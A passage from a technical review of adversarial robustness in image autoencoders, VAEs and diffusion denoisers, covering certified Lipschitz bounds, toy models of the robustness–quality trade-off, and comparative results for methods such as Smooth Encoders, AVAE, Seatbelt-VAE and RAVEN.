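A larger β gives the image less influence on the latent. The noise grows towards that of the prior and the derivatives in $J$ shrink, both of which tend to increase the margin. When β is very large, reconstructions are so poor that the model fails the test even without an attack. But images decoded from random samples of the prior looked better on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as β rose. A change that increases robustness can therefore worsen a model's reconstructions but improve its generated images, so a study's conclusion may depend on which of the two it measured.

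### Guarantees fixed before training

Computing Camuto and colleagues' bound requires measurements from a trained model. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) instead limited the steepness of the encoder and decoder in advance. The ordinary VAE loss does not control this steepness between training images. A function's maximum steepness is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest $M$ for which $\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \le M\|x_1-x_2\|$ holds for all pairs of inputs. A network with a constant of 5 can magnify a change in its input by at most a factor of five.

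They also replaced the probability of one half in the definition of r-robustness with a level $\rho$ that the designer chooses. If the decoder has constant $M_D$, the encoder mean has constant $M_E$ and the latent noise $\sigma$ is the same for all inputs, then every input has a margin of at least

$$R \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt{(1-\rho)\,(r/M_D)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}}{M_E}$$

The derivation has three steps:

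1. Two outputs can differ by more than $r$ only if their latents differ by more than $r/M_D$.
2. The squared distance between the clean and attacked latents averages at most $M_E^2\|\delta\|^2 + 4\|\sigma\|^2$, where the second part comes from the random draws.
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this squared distance exceeds $(r/M_D)^2$ is at most its average divided by $(r/M_D)^2$. Setting that ratio to $1-\rho$ and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives the margin.

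If the expression under the root is negative, this formula gives no guarantee. A second formula, based on the tail of the chi-squared distribution, sometimes gives a stronger guarantee, and the certificate uses the larger of the two values. Neither formula relies on a linear approximation, and a version for input-dependent noise also covers attacks that change $\sigma$.

To enforce the constants, Barrett and colleagues repeatedly adjusted each layer's weight matrix so that it did not stretch its input in any direction, used an activation function that cannot amplify differences, and multiplied each layer's output by a fixed factor. For example, three layers, each with a factor of 2, give a constant of 8.

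Their MNIST experiments used $r = 8$ and $\rho = 0.5$. With $\|\sigma\| = 0.1$, the formula guarantees a margin of 0.22 when both constants are 5 and 0.053 when both are 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these margins are root-mean-square changes of about 2 brightness levels and half a level per pixel. By the same measure, $r = 8$ allows the output to change by about 73 levels per pixel, so the certificate is far from guaranteeing that the picture will look the same.

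The guarantee is also conservative. Markov's inequality uses only the average distance, and when the noise is fixed, it contributes $2\|\sigma\|^2$, half the amount in the formula. The margins estimated by attack exceeded the guaranteed ones in every test, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are often loose.

The trade-off was clearer in the experiments. Lipschitz-limited VAEs had larger average margins than an ordinary VAE. As the constants fell, the margins grew but the log-likelihood of the reconstructions dropped. Barrett and colleagues put the useful range of constants at about 5 to 10. Smaller constants harmed reconstruction too much, and larger ones left the models no more robust than ordinary VAEs. The amount of latent noise mattered far less than the constants. The limits also spread the latents well beyond the prior, which could spoil images generated from the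 prior, but a greater weight on the divergence term reduced the mismatch. These were small, fully connected networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the same range may not hold for a large image autoencoder.

### A toy autoencoder

The following calculation is only an illustration of where quality is lost. It treats an image as a sum of independent components, some coarse, such as the overall brightness of a region, and some fine, such as the grain of a fabric. One component has a Gaussian value $x$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The autoencoder returns $kx$, and the attacker may shift the input by up to $h$. The autoencoder's target is the clean image.

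The attacker does most damage by pushing in the direction that adds to the existing error, so the worst-case squared error is

$$\big(|x|\,|1-k| + |k|\,h\big)^2$$

Perfect copying, $k=1$, leaves an error of $h^2$. Erasing the component, $k=0$, leaves $x^2$. For a Gaussian, the average of $x^2$ is $s^2$ and the average of $|x|$ is $ms$, with $m=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$. For $k$ between 0 and 1, the average worst-case error is therefore

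$$s^2(1-k)^2 + 2msh\,k(1-k) + h^2k^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

$$k = \frac{s\,(s-mh)}{s^2-2msh+h^2}$$

The best $k$ is 0 when $s \le mh \approx 0.80h$, which erases the component, and 1 when $s \ge h/m \approx 1.25h$, which copies it unchanged. At $s = h$, the best $k$ is exactly 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, components with a standard deviation below 0.025 of the brightness range are erased, and those above 0.039 are copied unchanged.

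| Standard deviation of the component, in brightness levels | Best $k$ at a budget of 8 levels | Clean squared error, as a share of the component's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 7.2 | 0.25 | 57% |
| 8.0 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 8.8 | 0.73 | 7% |
| 9.6 | 0.92 | 0.7% |
| 10.4 | 1 | 0% |

In photographs, coarse structure usually varies much more than fine texture, so the output loses fine detail. The gain in robustness can also be smaller than the loss in clean accuracy. At $s = h$, halving the component lowers the average worst-case error by only 10% compared with copying it, but raises the clean error from zero to a quarter of the component's variance.

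The formula for the worst-case error is a special case of a result for linear regression. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved that the strongest attack on a linear model increases each absolute error, before squaring, by the budget times a norm of the model's coefficients. They also found the budget above which the best model ignores its input. In the toy case, this budget is the lower threshold of $0.80h$. When the budget limits each input value separately, adversarial training behaves much like Lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients exactly to zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable coefficients. Adversarial training of linear models thus generally tends to erase weak components.

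The toy model unrealistically lets the attacker use the whole budget on every component at once. In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) analysed an attacker with a single budget for the whole signal. In their model, the signal lies in a low-dimensional subspace and arrives with Gaussian noise. The best linear estimator first discards everything outside the subspace, which removes part of any perturbation without losing any of the signal. It then shrinks what is left. If the attack has more energy than the signal, the estimator returns zero.

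With a signal energy of $S$, noise energy $\nu$ inside the subspace and attack energy $\epsilon^2 < S$, the squared error on unattacked inputs is

$$\frac{S\,\nu}{S+\nu-\epsilon^2}$$

For $S=1$, $\nu=0.16$ and $\epsilon^2=0.25$, the robust estimator's clean error is 0.176, which is 27% higher than the 0.138 of an estimator that ignores attacks. With no noise, the formula gives zero clean error for any attack weaker than the signal. The best estimator then copies its input when the attack is weaker than the signal and erases it when the attack is stronger. The gradual transition in the toy model disappears because the length of a long random vector hardly varies.

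Krainovic and colleagues also showed that training on random Gaussian noise of the right strength gives the same estimator as adversarial training. In the numerical example above, the added noise needs an energy of 0.31 inside the subspace, slightly more than the attack. In their tests with neural networks, random noise worked about as well as adversarial training for denoising photographs, but it could do worse for removing blur and for reconstructing images from incomplete measurements. For classifiers, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that Gaussian noise gave almost no protection against PGD. An experiment on a generator therefore needs a random-noise control to show whether its results come from the adversarial search.

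### Sharp output requires sensitivity

All of these calculations measure quality by squared error or likelihood, which can both favour blur. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, studied realism instead. They considered restoration methods that always return the same output for the same input, such as a network that enlarges a small photograph. The restored pictures should look like real photographs, and should also fit the degraded inputs they came from. Ohayon and colleagues combined both demands in a distance $W$ between two distributions, one of real images paired with their degraded versions and one of restored images paired with the same inputs. A perfect method would have $W = 0$. They proved that the Lipschitz constant of any such method satisfies

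$$M \;\ge\; \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are positive constants that depend on the images and the degradation. As the output approaches perfect realism and consistency, the sensitivity grows without limit.

Many sharp photographs fit the same degraded input, so a realistic set of outputs has to include that variety. A deterministic network can produce it only from differences between its inputs, so it must map nearly identical inputs to visibly different pictures. The theorem applies only if the degradation loses information, since otherwise each input would have only one correct output.

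Ohayon and colleagues tested 14 networks that enlarge images, using attacks that changed each input pixel by at most one brightness level. Networks with more realistic output tended to be more sensitive to the attacks. Some networks lay far from this trend, which is consistent with the theorem because it sets only a minimum sensitivity, and an inferior network can exceed it. In a second test, they attacked 1,000 degraded face images to make the restored faces look female. The share that a classifier labelled female rose from 63.3% to 72.2% for GFPGAN, which produces sharp faces. It fell from 59.1% to 56.9% for a network trained only to minimise pixel error, which produces blurrier faces.

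A lossy autoencoder resembles this setting if the latent is treated as the degraded input and the decoder as the restorer. Past some point, making the decoder less sensitive would then reduce either the sharpness of its output or its fidelity to the latent. Ohayon and colleagues did not test autoencoders, and their constants are unknown for any real model, so the theorem cannot be used to tell whether current decoders are near the limit. A decoder that is more sensitive than its realism requires could improve in both robustness and realism. The theorem also does not cover methods that draw fresh random numbers, as diffusion samplers do, because the variety in their outputs need not come from the input.

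### Why a denoiser needs equivariance

A little algebra supports Briglia and colleagues' case for equivariance. Write $a$ for $\bar\alpha_t$, the share of signal in the noisy image at a given step. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the noise, the denoiser receives

$$x_t' = \sqrt{a}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\,(\varepsilon+\delta)$$

The sampler estimates the clean image by subtracting the predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$ and rescaling:

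$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t' - \sqrt{1-a}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt a}$$

An invariant denoiser predicts the same noise as before. Even if that prediction is exactly right, $\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon$, the estimate becomes $x_0 + \sqrt{(1-a)/a}\;\delta$, with the disturbance still in the picture. At $a=0.5$ it passes through at full strength, and at $a=0.01$ the rescaling makes it about ten times as large. If the denoiser instead predicts $\varepsilon+\delta$, the disturbance cancels and the estimate is $x_0$. Briglia and colleagues therefore train with

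$$\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)-\varepsilon\|^2 + \lambda_t\,\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t') - [\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)+\delta]\big\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary diffusion loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda_t$, has the form of the TRADES term with $\delta$ added to the target. They also found in experiments that invariance damages the model. Other researchers have derived a similar loss from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains against the worst data distribution within a set distance of the real one.

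Briglia and colleagues offer a second justification, which treats the perturbation as an extra noising step that adds its own term to the variational bound. This argument is less convincing than the algebra above because it assumes the perturbation is Gaussian, although they note that the distribution of an optimised perturbation depends on the attack and on the model's current weights.

If a denoiser were perfectly equivariant, satisfying the second term for every input and every small $\delta$, its noise prediction would have to be $x_t/\sqrt{1-a}$ plus a constant. Substituting this into the formula for $\hat x_0$ cancels $x_t$, so the estimated clean image would be the same for every input. The ordinary loss has to prevent this collapse, as it does for an invariant autoencoder.

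### A toy denoiser

A second illustration puts numbers on the difference. The data are single numbers $x_0$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and $a = 0.5$, so $x_t$ also has variance 1. A linear denoiser predicts the noise as $c\,x_t$. The estimate of the clean value is then $k\,x_t$, with slope

$$k = \frac{1-c\sqrt{1-a}}{\sqrt a}$$

The ordinary loss is lowest at $c=\sqrt{1-a}=0.707$, which gives $k=\sqrt a=0.707$. This is the correct estimate for clean data.

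If $x_t$ shifts by $d$, the predicted noise changes by $cd$. Invariance penalises this change, which pushes $c$ towards 0 and $k$ towards $1/\sqrt{0.5}=1.414$, so the estimate retains more of any disturbance in $x_t$. Equivariance requires the predicted noise to change by $d/\sqrt{1-a}$, which pushes $c$ towards 1.414 and $k$ towards 0. This removes the disturbance but also real variation between images.

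With a penalty of weight $w$, the equivariant loss can be written in terms of $k$. At $a = 0.5$, apart from a constant, it is

$$(0.707-k)^2 + w\,d^2k^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $k = 0.707/(1+wd^2)$. For $wd^2 = 0.1$, equivariance gives a slope of $0.707/1.1 = 0.643$, and invariance with the same weight gives 0.771. Both raise the mean squared error of the clean estimate from 0.500 to 0.504, but they have opposite effects on the pictures. Equivariance cuts the variance of the estimates by 17%, while invariance increases it by 19%. The size of the effect depends on the units of the perturbation. If it were measured on the noise $\varepsilon$, as in Briglia and colleagues' formula, a penalty of 0.1 would give a slope of 0.673.

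As in the toy autoencoder, equivariance lowers the slope proportionally more for components with less real variation. If a component has variance $v$, the noisy input has variance $V = av+1-a$, and equivariance multiplies the correct slope by $V/(V+wd^2)$. Late in generation, at $a=0.99$, the same penalty of $wd^2=0.1$ lowers the slope from 0.995 to 0.905 for a component with standard deviation 1, and from 0.50 to 0.08 for one with standard deviation 0.1. Briglia and colleagues reduce this loss by permitting smaller shifts as the noise falls.

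The linear model has one slope everywhere, whereas a trained network can respond strongly to differences between real images and weakly to changes that lead away from them. If the data formed well-separated clusters, the correct denoiser at low noise would already return nearly the same clean image for every input close to a given cluster, and equivariance there would add almost no error. The linear model also covers only one denoising step, so it cannot show how errors build up or cancel over a thousand steps. Its response to a shift depends only on the shift's size, so adversarial search has no separate role in it.

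The analysis's most useful prediction is that the effect of adversarial training on output quality depends on the training data. If someone adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training images, an ordinary diffusion model learns to reproduce the noise as if it were real variation. The adversarial penalty suppresses that noise exactly as it suppresses real texture of the same strength. Adversarial training should therefore lower quality when the weak components of the data are real detail, and raise it when they are corruption and the outputs are compared with clean images.

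## Small controlled experiments on autoencoders and VAEs

Between 2019 and 2024, several groups tried to make small autoencoders resist adversarial attacks and measured the effect on their output. Some trained on adversarial examples, while others changed the model, its loss or the way it runs at test time. The networks were far smaller than the autoencoders inside current image generators, and most of the images were handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing or small portraits. Digits contain almost no faint texture, so they are a poor test of the prediction that adversarial training erases faint detail.

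Many of these researchers wanted the latent mainly as an input for other programs. They froze the encoder, trained a classifier on its latents and attacked the classifier. A good score means the latent still contains the information the classifier needs, but the decoded image could be blurred or wrong.

### Smooth Encoders

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, started from a gap in the VAE's training objective, the ELBO. Up to a constant, the average ELBO over a whole dataset equals

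$$-D_{KL}\big(\hat\pi(x)\,q(z|x)\;\|\;p(x|z)\,p(z)\big)$$

where $\hat\pi(x)$ is the share of the training set made up by image $x$. For an image outside the training set this share is zero, and the encoder's output $q(z|x)$ for that image drops out of the objective. The ELBO therefore does not determine where the encoder sends a picture that differs from a training image by a few brightness levels.

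They showed this with a toy VAE that used probability tables instead of networks. After training, the decoder's output changed smoothly from one latent to the next, but the encoder's entries for unseen images kept their random initial values. A real encoder shares its weights between inputs, so its output for unseen images is not arbitrary, but the loss doesn't keep it steady. The decoder has less of this problem because it trains on noisy latents.

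The Smooth Encoder method therefore regularises the encoder and leaves the decoder's objective alone. Each training step runs as follows:

1. PGD searches within the budget for a perturbed image $x'$ whose latent distribution lies as far as possible from that of the clean image $x$.
2. The encoder computes both distributions, with means $\mu$ and $\mu'$ and covariances $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$.
3. The decoder reconstructs $x$ from a latent $z$ drawn from the clean distribution.
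4. Both networks update their weights to reduce the loss

$$\frac{1}{2v}\|x-D(z)\|^2+\tfrac12\big(\|\mu\|^2+\|\mu'\|^2+\text{Tr}(\Sigma+\Sigma')\big)+W_\gamma(q,q')$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, with $v$ as the assumed noise variance of the pixels. The second keeps both latents close to the prior. The third, $W_\gamma$, is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It includes an entropy term that stops the encoder's noise from vanishing, and the factor $\gamma$ sets its strength. If the encoder's noise is the same for all inputs, the attack maximises the squared distance between $\mu$ and $\mu'$. The decoder never trains on $x'$, so this method can harm the output only through the encoder's latents.

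Cemgil and colleagues tested the latents by training linear classifiers on them to predict 17 attributes of CelebA portraits. They then attacked each classifier with 100 steps of PGD from 10 random starting points, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 of the brightness range (about 26/255). Accuracy under attack was zero for every attribute with an ordinary VAE. With the Smooth Encoder, it was 86.5% for baldness, 84.4% for moustaches and 33.0% for eyeglasses, but 1.1% for smiling, 0.7% for gender and 0.6% for lipstick.

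The high scores are weak evidence that the defence works. Only about 2% of the people in CelebA are bald, so a classifier that always answers "not bald" is right about 98% of the time, and no attack can change its answer. Clean accuracy for baldness was 97.4%, no better than that classifier's. The defence achieved almost nothing for smiling, gender and lipstick, which divide the pictures much more evenly.

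A control experiment on ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST with coloured digits, compared adversarial perturbations with random ones of the same size. Random perturbations improved robustness a little and adversarial ones improved it much more, so the adversarial search itself mattered for this encoder. The Smooth Encoder paper measured only classification, but the same group reported image quality in its next paper.

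### The Autoencoding VAE

In Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, the decoder takes over the job of the attack. The idea came from a simple observation. If a VAE encodes and decodes the same coloured digit over and over, the picture drifts, so the encoder does not reliably recover the latent from which the decoder made a picture. The Autoencoding VAE, or AVAE, trains it to do so:

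1. Encode a training image and draw a latent $z$.
2. Decode $z$ into a picture, and treat that picture as fixed data, so that no gradient from the later steps reaches the decoder.
3. Encode that picture and draw a new latent $z'$.
4. Add a penalty of $\|z'-\rho z\|^2/(2(1-\rho^2))$ to the ordinary VAE loss, along with a term that keeps the encoder's noise from shrinking to nothing.

The main ColorMNIST comparison used $\rho=0.975$, which makes the penalty about ten times the squared distance. The decoded picture always differs a little from the original, so the encoder learns to ignore small differences of that kind. Training took 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary VAE, while a Smooth Encoder took 4 times as long.

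The ColorMNIST results below are for recognising the digit. The attack used 40 steps of PGD with 10 random starts.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Reconstruction error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1,369.2 | 12.44 |
| Smooth Encoder trained at 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 1,372.5 | 13.01 |
| Smooth Encoder trained at 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 1,374.9 | 11.72 |
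| AVAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1,371.9 | 15.46 |
| AVAE training applied to a finished VAE | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1,379.3 | 12.44 |

The Smooth Encoder trained at 0.1 lost nearly all its accuracy when the attacker's budget doubled to 0.2. AVAE, which is not trained for a particular attack budget, lost accuracy more gradually. The Smooth Encoder trained at 0.2 was the most robust model in the table at that budget and also had the best FID. The results have no error bars, though, so the 0.7 difference in FID could be due to chance.

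All the robust models reconstructed clean digits slightly worse than the VAE, but it is hard to tell how much worse. If the error is a sum over a 28-by-28-pixel colour picture with values from 0 to 1, then 1,369 means an average squared error of 0.58 per value, whereas a plain mid-grey picture would score at most 0.25. The figures therefore probably include a large constant. They can still be used to rank the models, but a 0.4% rise in the total may correspond to a much larger percentage rise in the actual error.

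The last row shows that FID computed on newly generated images cannot detect damage to the encoder. Cemgil and colleagues took a trained VAE, froze its decoder and retrained only the encoder, using images the decoder had generated. FID stayed at exactly 12.44 because a VAE generates new images with the decoder alone, but reconstruction error rose more than for any other model.

On CelebA, with an attack budget of 0.1, average accuracy under attack across the 17 attributes was 0.5% for the VAE, 32% for a Smooth Encoder trained with five PGD steps and 48% for AVAE. The rare attributes inflate these averages too. Reconstruction error rose from 7,204 for the VAE to 7,209 for the Smooth Encoder and 7,277 for AVAE. Cemgil and colleagues write that FID rose for AVAE in all their experiments, but in their own CelebA results it fell slightly, from 99.9 to 97.9. A model combining both methods was more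 robust than either, with an average accuracy of 53%, but had the worst FID, 109.4.

Clean accuracy for smiling also fell, from 87.7% with the VAE to 78.5% with AVAE, while the Smooth Encoder reached 86.9%. A smile changes relatively few pixels, so an encoder trained to ignore small differences may ignore some that help detect it.

The AVAE paper also compares its model with the earlier paper's stronger Smooth Encoder, which was trained with 20 PGD steps and averaged 43%. The comparison favours AVAE because the AVAE paper used 20-step attacks on CelebA, while the earlier paper used 100 steps and reports that accuracy is typically much higher under weaker attacks.

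### A penalty on the largest shift of the encoder

The AVAE and Smooth Encoder experiments show robustness only for the classifiers that Cemgil and colleagues happened to train. Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, looked for a guarantee that covers any classifier someone might later train on the latents. They proved that

$$\text{attacked loss}\;\le\;\text{clean loss}+\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x+\delta)\big)}$$

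Here $M$ is the classifier's largest possible loss on any single latent. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which guarantees that two distributions with a small divergence between them give similar probabilities to every event. An attack that barely changes the distribution of the latent therefore has little effect on the average loss of any model that takes the latent as input.

The bound is small only if attacks barely move the latent distribution. For example, if $M=3$ and the average worst-case divergence is 0.02, an attack can raise the loss by at most $3/\sqrt2\times\sqrt{0.02}=0.3$. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, a divergence of 0.02 corresponds to a shift of $0.2\sigma$ in the latent mean.

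The divergence under the root does not depend on labels, so Nguyen and colleagues added it to the VAE loss as a penalty and used PGD to find the worst perturbation. They chose the divergence over the plain distance between latents because an encoder can reduce that distance by shrinking all its latents, and the next layer can undo the shrinking with larger weights. The divergence measures a shift relative to the encoder's noise, so shrinking the latents and the noise together does not reduce it.

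They also explain why too strong a penalty does harm. If two pictures of different classes lie less than twice the budget apart, the picture halfway between them is within the budget of both. The penalty then pulls the latents of both originals towards the midpoint's latent, and the classifier may no longer be able to separate them.

On MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.1, Nguyen and colleagues' classifier reached 99.1% on clean digits and 98.0% under attack. A plain autoencoder with the TRADES penalty on its reconstructions had the same clean accuracy and 96.6% under attack. Adversarial training with labels reached 98.5%. To make the comparison fair, they removed the term that keeps a VAE's latents close to the prior, so the result is about robust codes, not a working generator. They didn't measure reconstruction or generation quality.

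They found VAEs unsuitable for harder images and switched to SimCLR, which learns latents by comparing altered copies of each image and has no decoder. On CIFAR-10, their adversarial penalty raised SimCLR's accuracy under attack from 0.6% to 42.6% at a budget of 8/255, but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 82.3%. On the digits, clean accuracy had barely fallen, as with TRADES.

### Training the decoder on attacked latents

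The methods described so far protect against changes to the image. Lu and Chen, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, trained a VAE's decoder to resist changes to the latent. On each batch, they first updated the whole model as usual. They then ran PGD on the latents to make the decoded images as different as possible from the clean reconstructions, as measured by SSIM. Finally, they updated the decoder alone to produce the original images from the attacked latents. They repeated the attack and decoder update a set number of times per batch.

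The attacks during training had an intensity of 0.05 in latent units. Lu and Chen then compared the model with an ordinary VAE under a range of intensities. The trained model resisted attacks better as measured by LPIPS, but its SSIM scores were better only under weak attacks and fell below the ordinary VAE's under strong ones. They attribute the reversal to the low training intensity, which would match the Smooth Encoder's collapse beyond its own budget. But that explanation does not account for the better LPIPS scores at the same intensities. The decoder may have learned to keep its output looking like a plausible picture, which improves LPIPS scores, while the strokes moved out of place, which worsens SSIM scores.

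This is thin evidence about quality. Lu and Chen show the results only as curves. The trained decoder also received extra updates on every batch, so some of its advantage may come from longer training.

### Disentangling penalties and hierarchical VAEs

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues tried to defend VAEs without using adversarial examples (*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, 2019). They reasoned that a VAE with too little latent noise can behave like a lookup table, in which neighbouring latents represent unrelated pictures. A small shift in the latent then changes the output completely. More noise makes the latents of different images overlap, which forces the decoder to produce similar pictures from nearby latents.

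They got this overlap from a penalty that other researchers had designed for disentanglement, the attempt to make each number in the latent stand for a separate property such as pose or colour. The penalty is the total correlation

$$D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of latents over the whole dataset. It is zero when the numbers in the latent are statistically independent. A VAE that multiplies this term by a factor β is called a β-TCVAE. As β rises, its likelihood falls less than that of a β-VAE. Willetts and colleagues are careful to say that the robustness does not generally come from better disentanglement, and that the penalty works by smoothing the model.

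Attacks on β-TCVAEs usually failed to produce the target picture, but the output was often a poor likeness of the original too. Reconstructions of clean images also lost detail as β rose. To recover that detail, Willetts and colleagues built a hierarchical VAE with several layers of latents and put the penalty on the top layer. The penalty gave little protection in an ordinary hierarchy, where the decoder reads only the bottom layer, because an attacker can ignore the other layers. They therefore let the decoder read all the layers and named the result Seatbelt-VAE.

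How much this helped depends heavily on the measure. On pictures of chairs and on 3D faces, the largest values of β increased the attacker's remaining distance from the target in the latent space by a factor of about ten million, but the negative log-likelihood of the target, measured on the decoded picture, only doubled. As with the β-VAE, the picture-based figure is more trustworthy.

Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the latents and attacked the VAE with a target picture from another class.

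| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VAE | 72% | 15% |
| SVHN, β-TCVAE | 69% | 46% |
| SVHN, Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, VAE | 57% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, β-TCVAE | 49% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, Seatbelt-VAE | 48% | 39% |

On house numbers, the Seatbelt-VAE improved both scores. On the more varied CIFAR-10 photographs, clean accuracy fell by nine points, the same pattern as in Nguyen and colleagues' results. To assess image quality, Willetts and colleagues report the ELBO and show sample reconstructions. As β rose, the Seatbelt-VAE's ELBO worsened more slowly than the β-TCVAE's, and its CelebA reconstructions kept more of each person's features. Willetts and colleagues describe its reconstructions as comparable to an ordinary VAE's and often better. But the Seatbelt-VAE is hierarchical, which makes it a more capable model to begin with, so this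 comparison does not show that the penalty left image quality unharmed.

Lu and Chen found the opposite effect of the penalty when they attacked the latent directly. On MNIST, raising β from 1 to 50 lowered their robustness score by 14% measured with LPIPS and by 12% with SSIM. Both findings can be true, because a stronger penalty can make the encoder less sensitive to its input, which places different pictures closer together in the latent space. The decoder must then turn small latent differences back into visible ones, and an attacker who alters the latent directly can exploit that, so robustness to altered pictures is not evidence of robustness to altered latents.

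### Random noise in the training images

Adding random noise takes much less compute than PGD, and Krainovic and colleagues showed that it can replace adversarial training for linear denoisers. Irobe, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tried the simplest version on a VAE in *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data*. They trained one model on MNIST and another on MNIST plus copies of the images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, about 13 brightness levels.

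Training on the noisy copies did not substantially improve accuracy under attack, and it increased the average squared distance between the latents of clean and noisy pictures from 0.89 to 3.24. This is probably because a VAE is trained to reproduce its input, so it learned to record the noise in the latent. In the analysis by Krainovic and colleagues, the target was the clean signal, and the estimator learned to discard the noise. The same noise can therefore make a model more or less sensitive, depending on the training target.

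Irobe and colleagues fixed the problem with a new prior for pairs of latents. Their model, RAVEN, receives two pictures derived from the same original and assumes that both latents are small Gaussian deviations from one shared latent. With means $\mu$ and $\mu'$ and an assumed deviation of variance $s^2$, the loss then includes

$$\frac{\|\mu-\mu'\|^2}{4s^2}+\frac{\|\mu+\mu'\|^2}{4(2+s^2)}$$

The first part pulls the two latents together, strongly if $s$ is small, and the second keeps the pair near the centre of the prior. This reduced the squared distance between clean and noisy latents to 0.53. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, classifiers trained on RAVEN's latents outperformed the other methods under severe attacks and matched them under very weak ones. Irobe and colleagues report no loss of reconstruction quality.

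RAVEN resembles a Smooth Encoder with random noise in place of PGD, but its decoder also learns to reproduce the noisy pictures. This encourages the model to preserve faint detail that pulling the latents of the clean and noisy pictures together would otherwise remove.

### Correcting the latent at test time

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, left training unchanged and corrected the latent just before decoding. Their method uses the decoder to detect the encoder's mistakes. If an attack makes the encoder map a handwritten 3 to the latent of an 8, the decoder produces an 8, which does not match the input. A search can then find a latent whose decoded image matches the input better.

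The search uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, a family of methods that wander through a space at random but spend most of their time in its probable regions. For an attacked picture $x^a$, the target distribution is

$$p(z|x^a)\;\propto\;p(x^a|z)\,p(z)$$

The chain starts at the encoder's latent. It follows gradients computed through the decoder, with some random motion, towards latents that are plausible under the prior and decode to something close to $x^a$. After a fixed number of steps, the decoder turns the final latent into the output image.

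Kuzina and colleagues bounded the remaining difference between the corrected latents and those of the clean picture. Part of it comes from stopping the chain too early, and part from the encoder only approximating the correct distribution, even for clean inputs. The rest shrinks faster than the square root of the perturbation's size, but only for very small perturbations. They report that in tests on digits, clothing and CelebA, the correction consistently made β-VAEs, β-TCVAEs and the hierarchical NVAE more robust, with no loss on clean inputs, for which it should bring the latent closer to the best one.

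The correction adds computing time because every step of the chain needs gradients through the decoder. A more serious weakness is that the assumed attacker knows the encoder and any classifier but has no access to the correction, so the attack is not adaptive. An attacker who knew about the chain could look for a perturbation whose effect survives it. GRILL's success against a defence that adjusts the latent also suggests that tests with older attacks overstate the protection.

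### Comparing the methods under the same attacks

These studies used different data, budgets and measures, so we cannot tell from their results whether adversarial training is better than the alternatives. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022) made the closest thing to a matched comparison in *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*. They attacked seven models in the same way, including one of their own, and computed the FID of newly generated images for each.

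Their own model is an autoencoder without a random latent, trained on adversarial examples. A single gradient step finds a perturbation, within the allowed size, that moves the latent far from its clean position. One penalty pushes the clean and perturbed latents toward the same mixture of Gaussians, and another keeps each perturbed latent close to its clean counterpart. The decoder trains on clean latents with added Gaussian noise.

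Each cell in the table gives the similarity (multi-scale SSIM) between the clean and attacked reconstructions, followed by FID. The attack is the maximum damage attack with an L2 budget of 3, which on MNIST is a root-mean-square change of about 27 brightness levels per pixel. The Lipschitz VAE is Barrett and colleagues' model with limited steepness.

| Model | Trains on adversarial examples | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
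|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | No | 0.27 / 43.2 | 0.29 / 70.2 | 0.46 / 59.0 | 0.58 / 69.5 |
| β-VAE | No | 0.36 / 42.7 | 0.32 / 73.8 | 0.49 / 61.7 | 0.60 / 75.7 |
| β-TCVAE | No | 0.38 / 45.6 | 0.35 / 73.9 | 0.60 / 62.6 | 0.71 / 75.1 |
| Lipschitz VAE | No | 0.41 / 59.5 | 0.34 / 79.5 | 0.65 / 65.6 | 0.70 / 77.9 |
| AVAE | No | 0.65 / 48.5 | 0.52 / 74.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Smooth Encoder | Yes | 0.60 / 47.3 | 0.62 / 72.3 | 0.69 / 61.3 | 0.91 / 72.7 |
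| Saseendran and colleagues' model | Yes | 0.82 / 39.4 | 0.77 / 64.9 | 0.79 / 38.9 | 0.93 / 52.0 |

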